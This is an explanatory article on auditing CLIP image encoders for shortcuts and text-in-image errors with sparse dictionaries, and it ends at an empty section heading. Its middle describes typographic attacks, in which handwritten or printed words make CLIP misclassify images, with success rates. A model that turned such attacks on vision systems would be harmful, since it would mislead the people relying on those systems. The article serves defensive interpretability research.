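# Auditing CLIP image encoders for shortcuts, spurious correlations and text-in-image errors with sparse features

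## CLIP, shortcuts and sparse replacement models

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Each model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Matching pictures and phrases get vectors that point in similar directions, so a user can sort pictures into categories by writing the categories' names. Developers have since built CLIP encoders into image search, image generators and chat systems that accept pictures. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) lists healthcare, remote sensing and content moderation among the fields that use these encoders.

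A CLIP model may classify a bird by the water behind it, or a jar by the words on its label. Researchers use sparse-feature audits to find such shortcuts inside the image encoder. They break its activations into thousands of simpler features, look for features that should have no bearing on the answer, and try to remove their influence. The removal is useful only if it works on new images and barely reduces accuracy on ordinary ones.

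### Matching pictures to captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover many subjects, they searched for text that contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs. The two encoders produce a vector for every image and text in the batch, and the training program compares each image with each text. Of the $N \times N$ comparisons, $N$ are real pairs and the rest are mismatches. The program adjusts both encoders to make real pairs more similar and mismatches less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others.

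The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image vector and the text vector:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $t$ is the text, and $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

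Zero-shot classification uses the same formula with no further training. The user writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories) without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

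An invented example shows how a small change can flip such a prediction. Someone photographs a mug, writes the word "clock" on it, and photographs it again. The probabilities below come from multiplying each cosine by 100, the largest scale factor Radford and colleagues allowed, and applying a softmax, which converts the results to shares that add up to one.

| Class | Cosine, plain mug | Probability | Cosine, mug with "clock" | Probability |
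|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.27 | 95.2% | 0.25 | 1.8% |
| bowl | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.22 | 0.1% |
| clock | 0.19 | 0.03% | 0.29 | 98.1% |

The evidence for a mug has barely weakened, but the written word added 0.10 to the score of a rival class. CLIP predicts the highest-scoring class, so this increase was enough to change the prediction.

### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, ResNets (an older convolutional design) and vision transformers. Sparse-feature audits mostly use the vision transformers, which are named ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. These encoders cut the picture into square patches, and the number after the slash is the side of each patch in pixels. ViT-B/32, for example, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. The encoder also adds a class token, a vector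 that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. The final state of the class token becomes the image vector.

All these tokens pass through a stack of layers (12 in ViT-B/32), each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads. For every token, each head computes a set of weights over all the tokens and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP block treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and maps the results, called neurons, back to a vector of the original size.

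Neither block overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what is already there, which for one token at layer $l$ gives

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

with $h$ running over the heads. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split the final state of the class token into the contributions of single heads and blocks. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, point out that the late attention layers make most of the direct contributions, while what the MLP blocks write directly to the output hardly changes from image to image. Neurons matter mainly through what later attention heads pick up from them. A shortcut in CLIP is therefore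 likely to run through several components, from a patch through an MLP block and a later head to the class token.

### Shortcuts, and why CLIP responds to written words

A spurious cue, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Backgrounds are a standard example. In the Waterbirds benchmark, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background (water or land) usually but not always matches the bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour can stand in for gender. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses both datasets. A watermark can become a cue if one photo agency supplied most of the pictures of a subject. A colour cast (a tint over the whole picture, for example from a lamp or scanner) can become one in the same way.

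CLIP can learn demographic associations without any quirk in how its training data was collected, because captions on the web already contain them. In an account of its 2021 research on CLIP's neurons, OpenAI described a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and another neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, so removing a feature altogether to improve one task can hurt performance on another. For example, water is background when classifying birds, but it is relevant when one of the classes is "lake".

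Written text is the cue most distinctive of CLIP. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned optical character recognition, the conversion of pictured words into text, during pre-training without being set that task. The training objective probably explains why. A photograph of a shop front, a book cover or a political poster often shares words with its caption, so an encoder that registers those words can easily pick one caption out of 32,768. This is an inference from the objective, and a count of how often web captions repeat words in the picture would strengthen it. The languages CLIP reads also fit this explanation. OpenAI filtered the training text to English, and Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons that responded to the meaning of words in English and, to a limited extent, in other languages written in Latin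 letters. They found no word in another script that the model mapped to its meaning.

The same work named typographic attacks and was the first to demonstrate them. Radford had noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and proposed the attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images. The early examples needed only pen and paper. In an OpenAI photograph reproduced by the news site The Decoder, CLIP took an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also describes an automatic version that printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With the word "trash", CLIP classified 95.4% of them as waste containers, although the text changed under 8% of the pixels. "Shark" led it to classify 62.2% as great white sharks, "meow" 46.5% as Siamese cats, and a string of dollar signs 36.4% as piggy banks.

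These well-known rates are a limited guide to today's audits. They come from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the encoder's activations) on a ResNet, rather than from zero-shot classification with a vision transformer. The team also searched for effective words by inspecting neurons and trying short class names, so the rates describe strong attacks, not the average word. Later CLIP models still have this weakness. *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark since published in final form by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), finds that misleading text causes large shifts in zero-shot predictions. It also finds that digitally added text works as well as real text in the scene, which matters because most experiments add the text digitally.

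### Why single neurons are poor units for an audit

The dollar-sign attack came from finding a neuron that responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Only some shortcuts come close to having their own neuron, which an auditor could switch off. Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of their model and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, and the remaining 6% could not be interpreted. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

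In CLIP's vision transformer, Gandelsman and colleagues found a neuron whose description included stretch limousines, pinstripe suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. They then generated images containing concepts that shared neurons with a wrong class, and these images fooled CLIP at a significant rate. The usual explanation for this overlap is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also represent other concepts. If a neuron represents both watermarks and something useful, switching it off removes both.

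Redundancy adds a second difficulty, which also affects audits that use better units than neurons. Ablation means setting a component to zero or to its average value and measuring what changes. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 in two ways. When they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the later layers run on the altered input, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged out only the contribution that flowed from those neurons through later attention heads to the output, and kept the later layers from adjusting, accuracy was 29.6%. Accuracy was higher in the first case because later components partly made up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. So if an auditor ablates a suspicious component and the prediction hardly changes, the model may still have been using that component.

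### Three kinds of sparse dictionary

To address mixed neurons, researchers learn a larger set of units, each active on few inputs and each with a direction that ideally represents one visual pattern. They call the set a dictionary and its entries sparse features. Three kinds of dictionary are common, and they support different claims.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few features. For an activation $x$,

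$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $n_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ says how active it is, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error term, the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Training keeps the error small while penalising the total activity of the features. On CLIP the result is less sparse than the name promises. Joseph and colleagues counted 300 to 700 active features for a patch token, against 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2, a small language model.

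An SAE shows which patterns are present at one point in the encoder and, for patch tokens, roughly where they are in the picture. An auditor can also change a feature's activity and see how the output changes. When Joseph and colleagues raised the activity of units in layer 11 one at a time, SAE features could steer the output towards about 550 words of a 5,000-word vocabulary, and neurons towards about 50. Much of that gain comes from the SAE having far more features than the layer has neurons, since a similar share of each was steerable.

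An SAE does not show how the encoder computed a feature from earlier ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a language model. Suppose that on one sentence, a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block affects a feature after the block. On another sentence, English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish feature might be active without affecting it. Because the MLP block is nonlinear, the strength of the connection changes with the input, so a result on one input does not carry over to the rest.

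Their answer is the transcoder, which learns to predict the output of the MLP block from its input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects features in the input, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ writes each active feature's direction into the output. This imitates the computation, where an SAE only describes a state. It also makes attribution simple. Attribution is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another feature or to the output, usually the activation times a gradient. Between feature $i$ in one layer's transcoder and feature $j$ in a later one, on the same token, the direct contribution is

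$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this input, $d_i$ the direction it writes and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ detects. The second factor is the same for every input. In a blind comparison on a language model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable and 38 of 50 SAE features, so the extra information about computation seems to cost nothing in readability.

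With one transcoder per layer, the same pattern tends to appear again in layer after layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids much of this repetition. Each of its features detects a pattern at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who developed the method on language models at the AI company Anthropic,

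$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad a^{\ell'} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}\, x^{\ell'}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the rebuilt MLP output at layer $\ell$, $x^{\ell'}$ the residual stream at layer $\ell'$, $a^{\ell'}$ the feature activations there, and JumpReLU a function that passes only values above a threshold. The price is size, because every feature needs a separate output direction for each layer it writes to. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, needed 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors to train a CLT for a language model of one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

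Swapping a dictionary, such as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), into a network produces a replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes full and local replacement models. The full model replaces every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction, and the errors accumulate. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer language model, the full model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. How well CLTs work on CLIP's image encoder has to be measured separately. The local model is built for a single input. It adds the error terms back in and fixes the attention patterns at their values on that input, so its output equals the original's exactly.

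That equality holds by construction, however poor the dictionary, so it doesn't show that the dictionary is good. Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model to draw a graph of how features affect one another, then prune the graph to a circuit, a small set of connected features that accounts for most of the behaviour. To check the circuit, they perturb features in the original network and compare the resulting changes with the circuit's predictions. The changes mostly matched.

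A 2026 conference paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, gives a reason to insist on that check. In a toy model whose computation was known, CLTs represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. They reproduced the model's behaviour but misrepresented the steps that produced it, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

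Fixed attention patterns leave another gap that seems serious for typographic attacks. The graph shows what a head carried from a patch to the class token, but it doesn't show why the head attended to that patch. If the written word causes errors by drawing attention to itself, a CLT circuit will contain the result without the cause.

### The steps of an audit and how to score them

An audit of an image encoder has four steps: find a feature, name it, show that it drives the output, then change it and retest. The first step is mostly computational. The auditor ranks features by their attribution to a prediction, or looks for features that are more active on the model's mistakes.

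Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, which can mislead. Goh and colleagues studied an "East Africa" neuron whose strongest activations came from flags and country names. At medium activation strength, which is far more common, it responded mostly to ethnicity. An auditor who saw only the top images would have labeled it a flag feature and missed the demographic association.

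Attribution is not enough for the third step because it only estimates the feature's effect. The auditor has to ablate the feature, bearing in mind that other parts of the model may compensate (self-repair), or edit the picture by adding or removing the watermark, tint or word. The last step is to change the encoder, for instance by holding the feature at zero on every image, and test the altered model on images that were not used to choose the feature. Without this step, the auditor has a hypothesis about a shortcut, possibly a good one, but has not repaired the encoder.

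Clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary images, is useful for measuring how much a repair reduces accuracy on those images, but it is a poor way to detect the fault. In an invented test set of 1,000 birds, 450 water birds are on water, 450 land birds are on land, and 50 of each are on the wrong background. A classifier that uses only the background gets 900 right, an accuracy of 90%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the model handles worst, is zero here, which reveals the fault.

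The third measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It needs no threshold, so it suits questions such as whether a feature's activation separates watermarked pictures from clean ones. However, if a colour cast raises every picture's score by the same amount, their order and the AUC don't change, even though a classifier with a fixed threshold starts to make mistakes.

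## How closely sparse replacements reproduce the image encoder

Tracing a prediction through a replacement model shows auditors how the replacement made it, but this applies to CLIP only to the extent that the two models compute alike. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured that similarity in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* They trained CLTs on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 with three image collections: CIFAR-100 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories), COCO (everyday scenes) and ImageNet-100 (100 of ImageNet's categories).

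### Rebuilding the MLP outputs

Each of the 12 layers has an encoder that maps each token's 768 activations just before the MLP block to 12,288 features. As in the language-model CLTs, the rebuilt MLP output at layer $j$ is a sum over that layer and all earlier ones, $\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W_{\text{dec}}^{i \to j}$, where $z_i$ is the vector of feature activations at layer $i$. The CLT processes each token separately. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}_j$ and the true MLP output, summed over layers, and always uses activations from the unmodified CLIP as input.

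Chatzoudis and colleagues compared three rules for keeping the features sparse. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and is trained with a penalty on feature activity. ReLU-Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ largest positive values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Abs-Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ values largest in magnitude, so features can also be negative. With $k = 128$, about 1% of the features are active on each token. But ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens and 12 layers, so one image can still involve 76,800 feature activations.

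The main measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of variance in the MLP outputs that the reconstruction explains. Averaged over layers and tokens, it was mostly between 0.89 and 0.95, with a high of 0.954 (JumpReLU, COCO, ViT-B/16) and a low of 0.850 (Abs-Top-$k$, ImageNet-100, ViT-B/32). For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, ReLU-Top-$k$ reached at least 0.96 at the first and last layers (0 and 11) but dipped to about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9, where JumpReLU and Abs-Top-$k$ fell to between 0.80 and 0.84. ViT-B/16 was generally easier to reconstruct, perhaps because each of its smaller patches covers less of the image.

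In ViT-B/32, 49 of the 50 tokens are patches, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects the patches. The class token has little effect on that average, even though the prediction is read from it alone.

### Replacing the MLP blocks in a running encoder

A good fit at each layer doesn't guarantee a good replacement, because every layer works on what the earlier ones produced. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this with cascaded replacement. To replace layers 7 to 11, for example, the procedure is as follows:

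1. CLIP runs normally up to layer 6. The CLT computes its features for these layers along the way, because they help to rebuild later outputs.
2. At layer 7, attention runs as usual. The CLT then adds its reconstruction to the residual stream in place of the MLP output.
3. The residual stream now differs slightly from CLIP's. The attention block at layer 8 reads the altered stream, so it may weight the patches differently as well as pass the error between tokens.
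4. The CLT computes its layer-8 features from this altered stream, although it saw only unaltered ones in training, and adds a new error. The same happens at each layer up to 11, after which CLIP compares the class token with the text vectors.

In a CLT, errors can also spread directly to later layers. A feature that is wrongly active at layer 7 also writes to layers 8 to 11, so one mistake affects several reconstructions.

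The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for the ReLU-Top-$k$ CLTs. In the class-token column, the CLT replaces the MLP output only for that token, in all 12 layers. In the remaining columns, the CLT replaces the MLP output for every token.

| Dataset and encoder | Original CLIP | Class token, 0–11 | All tokens, 10–11 | All tokens, 7–11 | All tokens, 3–11 | All tokens, 0–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
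| CIFAR-100, B/32 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 61.20 | 62.08 | 54.84 | 51.12 |
| CIFAR-100, B/16 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 65.98 | 65.56 | 60.75 | 58.82 |
| COCO, B/32 | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 43.10 | 41.34 | 39.12 |
| COCO, B/16 | 43.56 | 43.62 | 43.92 | 43.58 | 42.66 | 42.08 |
| ImageNet-100, B/32 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.58 | 80.44 | 75.36 | 68.90 |
| ImageNet-100, B/16 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 84.36 | 84.32 | 82.64 | 80.94 |

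Replacing the class token's MLP outputs with sparse reconstructions barely reduces accuracy, but this is a fairly weak test because CLIP's own MLP blocks still process every patch, and attention still carries the results to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues had already found that the MLP blocks' direct contribution to the output hardly changes from image to image. A reconstruction that captured little more than the average output might therefore preserve accuracy too. Replacing the class token's MLP outputs with their averages would test this, but Chatzoudis and colleagues report no such control.

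Late replacement is easier for a different reason. An error in a patch token affects the prediction only if a later attention block carries it to the class token, and few such blocks remain near the end. None follow the last MLP block, so replacing only that block's output for the patch tokens left CIFAR-100 accuracy unchanged at 61.65%.

In the early layers, accuracy drops gradually as replacement starts earlier. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, it was 59.96% when replacement began at layer 5, 57.32% at layer 4 and 54.84% at layer 3. These losses matter to auditors because many simple cues, such as a colour cast, probably enter the computation in the early layers. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced how a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP recognises icons for abstract ideas and found that colours and simple shapes dominated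 the early layers.

Average fit predicts these losses poorly. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, JumpReLU and ReLU-Top-$k$ had almost the same $R^2$ (0.9366 and 0.9369), but with every MLP block replaced, accuracy was 62.45% with JumpReLU and 58.82% with ReLU-Top-$k$. JumpReLU has no fixed limit on active features, so some of its advantage may come from using more of them.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models. One replacement used a layer's own neurons, with most of them set to zero, and a trained linear map to correct the output. It matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what a dictionary reconstructs evidently doesn't affect the output. A greater concern for an audit is that a small part the dictionary fails to reconstruct may affect the output a lot.

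### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained ordinary transcoders, one per layer, on ViT-B/32 with the same sparsity rule. When they replaced only the class token's outputs, the CLTs were ahead by 0.14 to 0.40 percentage points. When they replaced every MLP output, the per-layer transcoders did better on all three datasets: 53.89% against the CLTs' 51.12% on CIFAR-100, 39.54% against 39.12% on COCO, and 70.10% against 68.90% on ImageNet-100. Since CLTs don't consistently imitate CLIP more closely, the reason to use them is that they make cross-layer contributions visible.

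On language models, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders. They scored attribution graphs by how far features, rather than error terms, explained the path from input to output. With 10 million features each, the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. The result on CLIP may differ because of the amount of training data. A 12-layer CLT needs 78 sets of output directions, while per-layer transcoders need 12. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 provide only 2.5 million tokens for ViT-B/32, which the training run repeats ten times. Draye and colleagues trained their language-model CLT on 300 million tokens.

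Their library, CLT-Forge, makes such training practical outside large companies. It splits the features across several processors and compresses the stored activations, which cut the storage for one run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. It also computes attribution graphs, collects the inputs that activate each feature most, and lets users intervene on features through a visual interface. Draye and colleagues demonstrated it on the language models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, where the CLTs explained 70 to 80% of the variance. An auditor of CLIP would have to adapt it to image patches. CLT-Forge trains on reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score, because optimising the score directly gave unstable results.

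Denser dictionaries might reduce the losses, but they would give an auditor more features to read. Ding and colleagues used per-layer transcoders with 49,152 features per layer, of which up to 1,024 could be active on a token, eight times as many as in the top-$k$ CLTs. Running both settings on the same images would show how much of the loss in the table comes from the size of the dictionaries used there.

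### Which layers build the final output

Since $\hat{y}_j$ is a sum, its parts show how much each earlier layer contributed. Let $c_{i \to j} = z_i W_{\text{dec}}^{i \to j}$ be the part from layer $i$. For one token, Chatzoudis and colleagues score it as

$$\frac{\langle c_{i \to j},\, \hat{y}_j\rangle}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2}$$

and average this over tokens and images. The score measures how far the part points in the direction of the whole, and the scores of all source layers add up to one. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional case, that one layer contributes $(5, 1)$ and another $(-1, 1)$. The total is $(4, 2)$, and the scores are 1.1 and $-0.1$. The negative score means that the second layer partly cancels the first.

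For patch tokens, most of the credit went to the layer being rebuilt. For the class token, the credit was spread over many layers, and some early ones scored at least as high as the final layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that this spread makes replacing the class token less sensitive to an error at any one layer.

To check the scores, they ranked the 12 source layers for each image and removed some of their contributions to the last MLP output of ViT-B/32. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 80.54% with all contributions, 74.94% without the highest-scoring one, and 80.56% with only the top four. On COCO, the result barely changed (43.26%, 42.98% and 43.02%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 61.65% to 59.68% without the top layer, and was only slightly higher, at 59.96%, with just the top four. Ranking by the class token alone raised the top-four result to 60.72%. The claim that four of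 the 12 layers recover the original accuracy therefore holds for two of the three datasets.

The test also removes contributions to only one MLP output, while the other 11 MLP blocks and all the attention blocks run unchanged, so it covers less of the encoder than "four of 12 layers" suggests. That output may not matter much. In *Prisma*, a paper on an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set the output of each MLP block in ViT-B/32 to zero in turn. Removing the last one raised the loss from 6.762 to 6.768, the smallest increase of the 12, while removing the one at layer 1 raised it to 6.889. A comparison with four randomly chosen source layers would have shown how much of the recovery was due to the ranking.

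Chatzoudis and colleagues do not audit any shortcuts or name individual features. Their closest experiment to an audit uses all of a layer's feature activations together to find training images with similar activations. For a photograph of surfing, early layers retrieved pictures with similar colours and layout, while late layers retrieved pictures of the same activity. An auditor could use this method to look for suspicious resemblances, such as a late layer retrieving watermarked pictures of different subjects. This would only suggest a possible shortcut, because retrieval does not show that the resemblance affected the prediction.

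### Dense dictionaries and improved losses

The *Prisma* toolkit supports more than 75 vision and video models and includes over 80 trained SAEs, along with transcoders for CLIP. Joseph and colleagues again found CLIP's SAEs far denser than GPT-2's, with about 2,000 active features per token in some layers of ViT-B/32. They offer several possible explanations. Images may carry more information per token than text does. ViT-B/32 also has only about 50 tokens per image, whereas GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 for a text, and the class token has to summarise the whole image. Finally, training methods developed for language may not suit images.

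Spreading the features over fewer tokens would explain much of the gap. Fifty patches with 500 features each give 25,000 activations per layer, which is within the range for a full-length GPT-2 text. But reducing the number of active features risks mixing concepts again. Some features in SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active features still responded to several unrelated things, and Joseph and colleagues suspect that the limit was too low. The top-$k$ CLTs described above used a limit of 128.

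They also found that inserting an SAE sometimes lowered the model's loss. SAEs with 64 active features for the class token lowered it at every layer from 7 to 11, with larger reductions at deeper layers. At layer 11, the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. But a less restricted SAE in the same place, with 386 active features on average, raised the loss to 6.7853. CLIP's transcoders raised the loss slightly at each of the 11 layers measured.

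The size of the improvement is hard to judge without knowing the scale. With the residual stream set to zero the loss was about 6.908, which is the natural logarithm of 1,000 and so the loss from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A normal loss as high as 6.762 suggests that the calculation used raw cosines, without the scale factor of up to 100 that CLIP applies. In that case,

$$L \approx \ln 1000 - (c_{\text{true}} - \bar{c})$$

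where $c_{\text{true}}$ is the cosine for the correct class and $\bar{c}$ the average over all classes. On this reading, the SAE raised the correct class's lead over the average from about 0.146 to 0.150. Accuracy depends on the lead over the strongest rival, so the loss doesn't reveal how many predictions changed.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but the mechanism is still unclear. Chatzoudis and colleagues also saw gains, with CIFAR-100 accuracy rising from 61.65% to 63.53% when they replaced the patches' MLP outputs in layers 8 to 11 with an Abs-Top-$k$ CLT. For an auditor, even a gain in accuracy is a departure from the original encoder. If the discarded "noise" included a spurious cue, the replacement would appear less flawed than the encoder people actually use.

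### Why equal accuracy does not prove equal mechanism

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual predictions change. In a supplementary test on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, Chatzoudis and colleagues compared predictions image by image. Replacing the class token's MLP outputs in all layers changed accuracy by 0.07 points but changed 10.4% of the predictions. Replacing the patches' MLP outputs in layers 7 to 11 changed accuracy by 0.05 points but changed 15.0% of the predictions. In both cases, the new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. Replacing the patches' MLP outputs in all layers changed 35.2% of the predictions.

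Auditors need the agreement rate between the replacement and CLIP for each combination of label and cue, because shortcuts tend to show on the minority of images where cue and label conflict. In the previous section's invented test set of 1,000 birds, 100 were on the wrong background. A replacement could agree with CLIP on 90% of the whole set but differ on all 100 of these, and so treat the background in the opposite way.

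A replacement could make the same predictions as the original model through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function, and fail on unusual inputs. They made small changes to the activations in a language model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues ran no comparable test on CLIP, so it is unknown how closely their CLTs' responses to such changes match the original encoder's.

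There is some evidence that transcoders can recover the real units of a computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions matched those vectors more closely than the SAE's did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. CLIP's MLP blocks were not built this way, and the dense activations in *Prisma* give some reason to doubt that their outputs are also sums of a few vectors.

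### What the error term can hide

An $R^2$ of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, and that tenth could easily include a shortcut. Suppose 1% of the training pictures have a watermark that covers two of the 49 patches. Only one patch token in 2,450 then contains the watermark, so a dictionary with no feature for it would be almost as accurate on average, however strongly the watermark influences the predictions for those pictures. A dictionary trained on CIFAR-100 may also lack features for written words, because most of the photographs are too small to contain legible text.

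If the sparse features miss a cue, the cue has no effect in a full replacement, and the auditor wrongly clears the encoder. A local replacement adds the error back, so its prediction matches the original model's, but the cue's influence comes from an error node that has no label and whose inputs can't be traced. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem when they studied a model's refusal of a malware request that used scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace why the model refused.

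*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transcoders as "maintaining computational equivalence" with the MLP block, but this holds only with the error node that its graphs include for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Larger dictionaries should shrink the error, but perhaps not to zero. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that better dictionaries have not improved our understanding of the error term and that it may be irreducible.

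Auditors can test whether the full replacement misses a cue by showing it and CLIP the same picture with and without that cue. If a watermark raises a class's cosine similarity by 0.05 in CLIP but only 0.01 in the replacement, the replacement has missed most of the effect, whatever its average $R^2$. This test only works for cues that auditors already suspect, so the replacement could still miss others.

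### What an MLP replacement leaves to attention

A CLT without any error would still explain only the MLP blocks. The class token starts with no information about the picture and gets all of it through attention. The layer scores above don't cover this transfer, because the CLT rebuilds each token from that token's own features. A high score for layer 3 means that features on the class token at layer 3 mattered, but it doesn't identify the patches that supplied their content.

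Dunefsky and colleagues extend attribution through an attention head in a way that shows exactly where the explanation stops. The contribution of patch $s$, through one head, to feature $j$ on token $t$ is

$$\alpha_{t,s}\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top} e_j \cdot x_s\big)$$

where $x_s$ is the patch's residual stream, $W_{OV}$ the matrix the head applies to the content it moves, and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ detects. The attention weight $\alpha_{t,s}$ says how strongly token $t$ attends to the patch. The part in brackets can be traced back to earlier features, but the method takes the attention weight as given.

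Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, when a language model answered a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that it had copied the letter B from the right option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct. The reason lay in the attention weights, which are harder to explain because each weight depends on pairs of features, one on the attending token and one on the token it attends to.

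The same gap can mislead an auditor who tries to repair CLIP. If a written word raises a head's attention to its patch from 0.1 to 0.4, the patch's contents have four times the influence on the class token. The auditor might switch off the MLP features for the word but leave the attention weight high, so the head keeps passing along the part of the word in the error term. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave attention to future work. Auditors who want to include it need either circuits built on the residual stream, which contains attention's output, or a transcoder that separates the contributions of individual heads.

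## Screening sparse features for unexpected influence on predictions

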